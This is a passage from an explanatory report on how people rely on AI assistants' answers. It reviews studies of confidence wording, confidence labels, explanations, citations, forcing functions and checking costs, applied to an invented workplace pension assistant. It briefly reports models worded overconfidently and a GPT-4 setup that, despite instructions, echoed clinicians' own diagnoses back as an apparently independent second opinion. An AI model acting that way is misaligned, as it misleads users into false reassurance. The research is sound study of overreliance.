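Early chat models rarely expressed how certain they were unless asked. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice exam questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt asked for one, the models tended to use confident phrases such as "I'm certain". Confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% expected from guessing. The wording was therefore informative, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

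Zhou and colleagues trace much of this overconfidence to post-training, in which developers adjust models towards the answers human raters prefer. The researchers found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. This adds to the problem Kalai and colleagues identified in benchmarks, which give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Somewhat newer models did better in English, but less well in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on the same exam questions in five languages. When GPT-4o worded an answer with near-total certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with confident wording than with hedged wording. The Llama models were not, so their wording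 gave no useful information about whether an answer was right.

A model might still use hedges consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 90%, people could learn what that model meant by the word. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement between its repeated answers, then averaged it over all the sentences containing a given phrase. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

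The prediction was off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different set. GPT-5's average error rose from 11 points to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 8 to 12, but its phrases all had similar averages, so which phrase it used made little difference to the prediction.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but this was largely because they were most consistent when they didn't hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences with no hedge. An HR officer may therefore learn something from whether an assistant hedges, but little from whether it writes "probably" or "perhaps". Newer models may use these words more consistently. A team can check by grouping its test answers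 by wording and counting how many in each group were right, but it would have to repeat the count for each subject.

### How people respond to hedged wording

People are less likely to rely on an answer that is hedged. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on about 90% of the answers with confident openings and to look up about 90% of those with hedged ones. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on those with confident ones, so a model that never mentions its confidence comes across as sure of every answer.

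In a second experiment, participants played 50 rounds with an assistant and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. For one group, the assistant gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy in every later round, but the group's scores stayed lower. With only 25 people in each group, the size of this lasting effect is uncertain. The result suggests that a few confident errors in an assistant's first week could lead staff to ignore its hedges even after the team has fixed the problem.

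Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

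| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly improved accuracy, while the smaller effect of impersonal ones ("It's not clear") could be chance. But the difference in accuracy between the two was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. They also made people less willing to use the system again.

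The random hedges seem to have helped by reminding people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Since the AI was wrong half the time and a search usually turned up the right answer, almost any reason to search was useful. Even so, the hedges only brought people back to roughly the accuracy of those who had no AI. Random hedges would help much less with an assistant that is right 85% of the time, and its users would probably learn to ignore them. Bo and colleagues' highlighting of low-probability words had a similar weakness, since it led people to reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice.

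How much people rely on confident or hedged wording also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues repeated the opening-words task with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language pair, who saw half of the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the Japanese-English bilinguals were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese.

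The researchers multiply each reliance rate by the model's error rate to estimate how often people would accept a confidently worded wrong answer. For GPT-4o, this gives 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. They assume that people follow wrong answers as readily as right ones. The estimate covers only confidently worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese, so the total number of accepted errors may differ less between the two languages. Still, an employer can't assume a hedge it has tested in English will work the same way after translation.

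### Displaying confidence as a label or a percentage

A product can show confidence separately from the text, such as "high confidence" or "85%". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied such displays with interviews, a survey and an experiment. The eight people interviewed all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some thought 85% was the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

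These readings lead to different decisions. An employee who thinks that 85% is the chance of the answer being right expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, and may call the pensions desk. If she thinks it means that 85% of the text comes from the policy, she may accept the figure in the answer without checking it. A label such as "answers with this mark were right 85 times out of 100 in our last test" would be clearer.

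The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check answers. People more often searched online or reviewed the sources it gave. All but 39 said they checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 said they always did.

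In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for its sources, icons plus a sentence about how far sources agreed, or nothing extra. The confidence cues were high or low (85% or 30% for the percentages) regardless of whether the answer was right.

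The confidence cues made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 with a low one. They also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them at 3.78 and 3.63. People trusted percentages significantly less than labels or source icons, although most of those interviewed had said they preferred percentages.

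Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of cue no longer had a significant effect on their trust, while the answer's correctness had a very large one. This is to be expected, because a confidence label is no longer useful once you know whether the answer is right. An employee who asks about her pension isn't told this, so the small effect measured before participants found out is the relevant one. It may also understate a cue's effect in practice, because participants were rating a stranger's conversation and had no decision to make.

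Showing high confidence can also lead to a larger loss of trust later. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative figures may be safer for this reason. But a figure that is always too low is also miscalibrated, and it could discourage staff from relying on the assistant's correct answers about leave.

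### Explanations and links to sources

The people interviewed wanted to see sources as well as confidence figures, so they could judge an answer for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested both sources and explanations. It gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. These are the shares of Theta's answers that people adopted as their own.

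| Shown with the answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even when the answer appeared alone, people adopted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Many participants would have answered wrongly anyway, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

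Explanations made people adopt more answers, both right and wrong. These explanations were supporting details, not a record of how the model reached its answer. The researchers obtained them by asking ChatGPT why the chosen answer was correct, and a model can produce such details as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Sources alone led people to adopt more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the reduction in wrong answers adopted.

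Which format is best depends on how often the assistant is right. Compared with showing sources alone, showing both raises the accuracy of people's final answers by 6.5 percentage points when the assistant is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when it is wrong. If people behave the same way with a better assistant, showing both leads to more correct final answers when the assistant is right more than 8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7) = 57% of the time. If adopting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold rises to 84%. An assistant that is right on 85% of pension questions is so close to this threshold that the team would have to test the two formats on its own staff.

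Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain all of this difference. People who opened a source still got the question wrong almost two thirds of the time, although all the sources were real and relevant.

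People also overlooked obvious errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People adopted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped some readers, but only three questions had them, and those questions may have differed in other ways too.

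### Explanations for people who can judge them

Specialists are better able to test an explanation than people answering trivia questions, who usually lack the knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

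Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The list of diagnoses gave no significant benefit. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they did so in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. With the list, counting only the diagnosis at the top, they did so in 63% to 80%.

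Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes. But the model was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when it made a list, so the groups received advice of different quality. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many cases, and another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the reasoning. The format probably helped a little, but better advice probably accounts for part of the 12.2-point difference.

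The results for wrong advice have a similar problem, because the two groups saw different errors and some may have been harder to spot. Out of 20 cases, the step-by-step version was wrong on four and the list on seven. Detailed reasoning didn't seem to make radiologists follow more wrong advice, which is the clearest difference from the trivia experiment. A pensions officer may likewise benefit from seeing how the assistant calculated a contribution, while an employee who doesn't know the rules may only find a wrong figure more convincing.

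### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied the effect of showing specialists the evidence behind each answer. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical texts up to three times, stopping when it rates the evidence as sufficient, then answers with links to the passages it used. On questions about skin-disease cases published after the models' training, the search raised the models' own accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2% for Llama 4 and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence as sufficient, less than half of the total.

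In the main study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question on their own, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model that a clinic could host itself. The physicians rated whether each passage had enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences but hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks they came from, so that a famous title wouldn't influence the ratings.

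The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The citations also helped indicate whether an answer was right. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time when they saw none. Physicians therefore had good reason to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported, and they did so, including when CORA was wrong.

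| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one without apparent support, but with it they did so in 15 of 23 cases. The overall rates of relative AI reliance and self-reliance, both about 64%, do not show this difference. By these counts, wrong advice led physicians to give up 17 of the 23 right answers they lost. In the other six cases, they abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, perhaps because they doubted themselves on a second look.

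The cells with wrong advice are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be much smaller than 57 points.

A more serious limitation is that Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. Each physician judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously, while those sure of their own answer may have dismissed both the passage and the advice. The rating would then reflect how persuaded the physician already was, and the passage might have had little influence. The wrong answers that seemed supported may also have come from harder questions, on which physicians were already less sure of themselves.

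The study by Chanda and colleagues had no group without citations, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of CORA's answer or of thinking about the question twice. Citations may have some influence of their own, since the paper cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose showing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

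The study may also understate the problem in everyday use. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so they presumably read more than most users would. Theta's users opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one, and half of the staff in Ali and colleagues' small survey rarely or never clicked on links. People who don't open a link can't notice when the passage fails to support the answer, so every cited answer may look supported to them.

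A passage about the right disease and drug can seem to support a wrong answer even when it doesn't establish the particular claim. Chanda and colleagues suggest that products show whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, and warn users when a search has found little. They also argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That may hold for exam questions with an agreed answer, but not for an employer's policy library. The outdated pension article does support a contribution of £3,200, so even reading it carefully would not reveal the error.

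### How a useful cue can make errors harder to catch

Confidence figures, hedges, explanations and links all have the same problem. They help people only to the extent that they indicate whether the answer is correct, and when the answer is wrong, the more persuasive they are, the more harm they do.

As an invented example, suppose the employer's assistant gives 200 pension answers, 170 right and 30 wrong. Staff follow 80% of the answers when none are marked. If the assistant marks some of them "supported by policy", staff follow 95% of the marked answers and 40% of the rest.

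| Answers that carry the mark | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 of 170 | 24 of 30 |
| 153 right and 12 wrong | 152 of 170 | 19 of 30 |
| 153 right and 27 wrong | 152 of 170 | 27 of 30 |

In the second row, the mark appears on 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and staff do better on both. In the last row, it appears on 90% of each, so it doesn't help staff tell right answers from wrong ones, and they follow more of both. The improvement on right answers is the same in both cases, so if the team measured only satisfaction or how often people used the assistant, it could easily mistake the useless mark for the useful one.

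Even the useful mark makes staff more likely to accept some wrong answers. They accept 95% of the 12 wrong answers that carry it, compared with 80% if there were no mark. Staff accept fewer wrong answers in total only because most wrong answers lack the mark, which makes them look less trustworthy.

Before adding any cue, the team should therefore count how many of the 30 wrong pension answers from its test would carry it. If all 24 wrong answers about part-time pensions link to the same outdated article, they would all carry a mark based on that link. Correcting the article would then help more than any change to how the assistant presents it.

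## Interfaces and work routines that make people check

A link or a confidence label leaves readers to decide whether to check an answer. A product team can also change the order of the work, or how much effort checking takes, so that people check answers they would otherwise just accept.

### How often people check without being asked

In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users sent 368,644 replies after a claim or recommendation they could have checked. In 28.7% of these replies, they asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

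The true rate could be higher, since chat logs miss checks made elsewhere. But it also counts "Are you sure?" as a check, which only asks the same system again. The rate varies widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, the most skeptical tenth had a question or dispute in over 70% of those replies.

People differ just as much in whether they check answers when an ordinary search engine is one click away. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. For every question, 82 people consulted a website that was not an AI tool, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People were not detectably more likely to check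 the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate either, partly because the researchers picked subjects on which sources conflict and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. A person who checked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right could easily find the chatbot's wrong date repeated elsewhere. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of person who consults several tools, rather than to the consulting itself.

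The figure of 82 out of 199 is probably too optimistic for a workplace. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

### When a check is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) draw on behavioural economics to suggest that people decide whether to engage with a task by weighing what they would gain against the effort it would take. Those who engage either do the task themselves or verify the AI's answer, perhaps using its explanation. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes verifying easier. If following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it doesn't help, which may be why explanations have not reduced over-reliance in so many experiments.

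A simple version of the comparison says that a check is worth making when:

Chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of checking

Users decide whether to check an answer based on their own estimates, which may be badly off. In an invented example, the employee returning for three days a week thinks there is a 1% chance that her pension answer is wrong. Avoiding the mistake would be worth £500 to her, and the pensions desk would find an error nine times out of ten. A call is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × £500 = £4.50 to her. If she expects to wait half an hour and values that time at £10, she won't call.

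A team can change each of the four terms:

- A notice saying that 24 of 80 such answers were wrong raises the first from 1% to 30%, and the call is then worth £135.
- A link to the outdated article costs almost nothing to open, but it can't reveal the error, so the second term is zero and so is the value of the check.
- Accountability and payment for accuracy raise the third, which matters most for HR officers, since the harm from a wrong answer mostly falls on somebody else.
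- A better tool for checking lowers the cost.

The account explains why trusting people checked less in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, since they would give the first term a lower value. It fits less well with the people who always or never checked, because anyone who weighed up each answer separately should have checked some and skipped others. These people may instead have judged the chatbot once and then stuck to a habit. If so, a design has to interrupt the habit as well as make checking easier.

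### Making people think before they see the advice

Medicine has long used cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out one alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice with three designs.

- **Decide first.** People answer alone before they see the advice, as in a two-stage experiment. They then have something to compare it with, and may wonder why the AI disagrees.
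- **Wait.** A message says for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image, which gives people time to form their own view.
- **Ask for it.** The advice appears only when people click a button. Those who wanted it may read it more carefully.

In the first two designs, people can do some of the thinking before the advice makes it seem unnecessary. Comparing their own answer with the advice then takes little extra effort, so the cost account predicts that more people will do it.

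In the experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people responded as follows.

| Design | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient | Made another mistake |
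|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 26% |

Forcing clearly helped, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy by much more than forcing could make up for, since people without any AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. The experiment found no detectable difference between the three designs, so it gives a team no reason to prefer one of them.

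Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the advice was wrong, which alone should have raised the total by nearly five points. The total rose by only one point, which suggests that forcing made people about five points worse when the advice was right. This is a rough inference from averages, and chance may account for the result. If the pattern held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time, since 19 × 0.21 is about the same as 5 × 0.79. With such an AI, forcing would make sense only where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

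The forcing designs burdened users less than the paper's emphasis on a trade-off suggests. Users rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. This is to be expected, because people who follow wrong advice without noticing have no reason to think badly of the system.

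The benefit was larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In this group, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements after wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, although both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient to remove. Researchers have since applied cognitive forcing to other kinds of work, including AI-assisted writing in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

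### Whether the person or the AI should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders among 70 American clinicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the analysis of a specially instructed GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the AI could then list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

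Clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers, which averaged 87% on their own. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so a smaller advantage for either order remains possible. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

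That result is little evidence about whether deciding first protects people when the AI is wrong, because the trial contained no planted errors. The AI was better at these cases than clinicians working alone, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. When clinicians went first, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each case a second time.

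The trial also showed that in the decide-first routine, the AI didn't always analyse the case independently of the clinician's answers, even though it was instructed to. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. An officer who shows the assistant her answer may get it back as a second opinion and feel reassured for no good reason. The software can prevent this by keeping her answer from the model until the model has given its own.

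### Tools and cues beside the answer

A less intrusive approach keeps the order of work the same and puts a means of checking next to the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the evidence, a button they had to click before continuing, or none of these.

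The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it. This is what we would expect if effort discourages people from checking, because the icon leaves them to find the evidence themselves while the button brings it to them. But some people who clicked may already have been skeptical, so the button may not explain the whole drop in trust. All the answers tested were also false, so the results don't show whether the button would lower trust in true answers just as much.

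Liao and Sundar also found that people believed false information more readily from a more conversational chatbot. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it used a warm style and emojis, though the style didn't affect how often they checked. An employer can avoid this problem at no cost by giving its assistant a plain style.

Some experiments measure only what people say they would do. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about a travel or service decision and about sleep. Half also saw source labels and a short message that the answer might be incomplete, with a recommendation to check authoritative sources. Their intention to verify averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41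 in the other half. Intention to rely on the answer did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment measured whether people intended to check, not whether they did. Its closest measure of behaviour was an expandable line marked "source information", which 42% opened with the cues and 27% without them, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The line opened only a brief neutral panel, and the source labels were generic ones such as "authoritative source A", so nobody could have verified anything. The cues may have made people more willing to check, but a real product would also have to give them something to check against.

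### How clarifying questions can reduce checking

Many assistants now ask a question or two before they answer, which should help them give the right answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect the reader. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone can install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

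| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who were asked questions first got answers that matched their stated preferences, while the other group got a randomly chosen option and so had more reason to ask for changes. The share of wrong answers for which people named the broken requirement fell from 38% to 30%, which could be due to chance.

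More worryingly, people who answered questions named the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in a part of the answer that a question had covered, compared with 37% when it was in another part. Being asked about a subject seems to make people think the answer is less likely to get that subject wrong. For example, the employer's assistant might ask the employee how many days she will work, then apply the outdated full-time rule anyway. Because she has just told it "three", she may assume that the figure takes her part-time hours into account.

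When asked about their usual habits with AI, 143 of the 180 participants said they often or always weighed up the options and looked into the details themselves.

### Whether extra steps survive in daily work

Any step that slows people down gives them a reason to get around it. Busy officers may click through a delay, type anything into a box where they must give their own answer, or ask the product team to switch the step off. The experiments were too short to rule this out, as Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes and Everett and colleagues' in an hour.

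Small signs of the problem appeared even in that time. In Everett and colleagues' study, 6 of the 43 clinicians who had to answer first departed from the procedure on at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, while nobody in the AI-first group departed from the instructions. This happened even though a member of the research team supported each session and the clinicians received $100 or $199. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people became less likely to message the chatbot as the six questions went on, though they visited other websites as often as before.

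There is little field evidence. Biswas and Lin studied real conversations, but nothing forced the people in them to check. There seem to be no published studies that follow a forced check through months of ordinary use and count how often staff bypass it. The objection is plausible, given how people respond to repeated alarms, but nobody has measured how serious the problem is with language models.

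Until someone does, a team should use such steps sparingly. If a forced check takes two minutes, checking all 400 answers in the invented test would take more than 13 hours, and officers would spend most of that time confirming leave answers that are right 99% of the time. Checking only the 80 answers about part-time pensions would take 2 hours and 40 minutes and still cover 24 of the 32 errors.

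The step should also require something that is hard to fake. An officer can tick a box marked "I have checked this" without checking, but entering her own figure at least leaves a record of what she thought. The team can then look at how long officers take and how often they change an answer. It can also plant known errors in the drafts, as long as it intercepts them before they reach an employee. If officers take three seconds and miss most of the planted errors, they are not really checking the drafts.

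### Two designs for the employer's assistant

The first design is for the pensions officer who confirms figures before a contract changes. Her screen shows the employee's new salary and the current rule, but hides the assistant's answer until she enters her own. She works out 8% of £24,000 and enters £1,920, which the system never sends to the model. The screen then shows the assistant's figure of £3,200, and she can't approve either figure until she has recorded which one is right and why.

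This works only if she takes the rule from somewhere other than the library the assistant searches. Otherwise both may arrive at the same wrong figure of £3,200, and she won't notice the error. Suppose she has the current rule, gets nine out of ten figures right on her own, and makes mistakes unrelated to the assistant's. Comparing the figures will then reveal about 22 of the assistant's 24 wrong answers on part-time pensions. Her figures will also differ from about 6 of its 56 right answers because of her own mistakes.

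At three minutes a case, the 80 answers take her four hours. The assistant saves her no work on these questions because she does every calculation herself. Its answers are a second opinion that can catch her six slips, and the employer has to decide whether that is worth having.

The second design is for the employee, who doesn't know the rules needed to calculate the figure herself. A button under each pension answer reads "Ask the pensions desk to confirm". It sends the desk her question, the assistant's answer and the article it used, so she doesn't have to wait on the phone or explain her case again. If this lowers the cost of a check from £10 to £1, a check worth £4.50 to her becomes worth making, even though she still thinks the chance of an error is only 1%.

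If half of the employees who ask about part-time pensions click the button, as nearly half did in Liao and Sundar's experiment, the desk will receive 40 requests and see about 12 of the 24 wrong answers. To catch the rest before they do harm, the employer could require confirmation when someone submits the form to change their hours. People who are only curious could still skip it. The desk would need to reply within a day or so, because a long wait would again make checking a burden.

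## Deciding which tasks to trust the model with

How far an employer should trust its assistant depends on the task. Requiring an officer to confirm every answer would waste time on questions like the date of the next public holiday, but letting every answer through could lead somebody to give up a guaranteed pension because of a wrong one. A team can work out much of how far to trust the assistant on each task from a few quantities.

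### When a check pays for itself

The employer faces the same comparison as an employee who wonders whether to call the pensions desk, but it can measure what she has to guess. For each kind of question, the team needs four figures:

- p, the share of answers that are wrong
- L, the average loss when someone acts on a wrong answer
- d, the share of wrong answers that a check catches
- c, the cost of one check

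If a model's answer is wrong with probability p and each uncaught error causes a loss L, the expected loss per answer without a check is p × L. A check that catches a fraction d of errors reduces that loss to p × (1 − d) × L. The check is therefore worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, exceeds its cost, c.

The team also has to know how accurate people are without the assistant. If employees who look up a rule themselves get it wrong 5% of the time, an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time is an improvement even if nobody checks its answers. It may not be an improvement if they would otherwise ask a colleague who is almost never wrong.

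Suppose the employer has corrected the outdated pension article and the assistant now gets 2% of answers wrong on every subject. An officer's check costs £3 and catches 80% of the errors. All the figures are invented.

| Decision | Loss per error (L) | Expected loss without a check | Loss that a check prevents | Expected loss with a check, plus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave balance | £20 | £0.40 | £0.32 | £0.08 + £3 |
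| Benefits claim | £500 | £10 | £8 | £2 + £3 |
| Pension transfer | £50,000 | £1,000 | £800 | £200 + £3 |

An employee who asks how many days of leave he has left should get an answer straight away, because checking it first would cost £3 and save only 32p. If the answer is wrong, the booking system will reject his request and someone will spend a few minutes sorting it out.

Another employee asks whether her health cover will pay for a course of physiotherapy. If the assistant wrongly says yes, she will pay £500 herself. Checking halves the total cost per answer, from £10 to £5. With these values of p, d and c, checking saves money whenever an error would cost more than £187.50.

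The pension transfer is harder. An employee wants to know whether she would keep her right to retire early if she moved her pension to another provider, and she can't undo the move. The £3 check is clearly worth buying, but it still leaves an expected loss of £200 per decision. Suppose a human adviser charges £100 and gets one such question in 1,000 wrong. The fee plus an expected loss of £50 comes to £150, less than the £203 for the assistant with a check. If the adviser got one in 200 wrong, the total would be £350, and the assistant would be the better choice. A more thorough check might cost less overall than either option. If a specialist charged £60 to review the assistant's answer and caught 98% of the errors, the total would be £80.

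### Where the calculation breaks down

The £200 is an average. One employee in 250 would lose £50,000 and the others would lose nothing. Most people would rather pay £200 than run that risk, so the calculation overstates the assistant's value when losses are large and irreversible.

The team may also not know p. For the benefits claim, a check is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than 0.75% of the time. If the assistant makes no errors on 100 test questions, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because the upper end of the 95% range is roughly 3/n when n independent questions produce no errors. The team would need about 400 correct answers in a row to bring that upper end down to 0.75%. For the pension transfer, a check is worthwhile at almost any error rate, but the team still needs to know p to decide whether to use the assistant at all.

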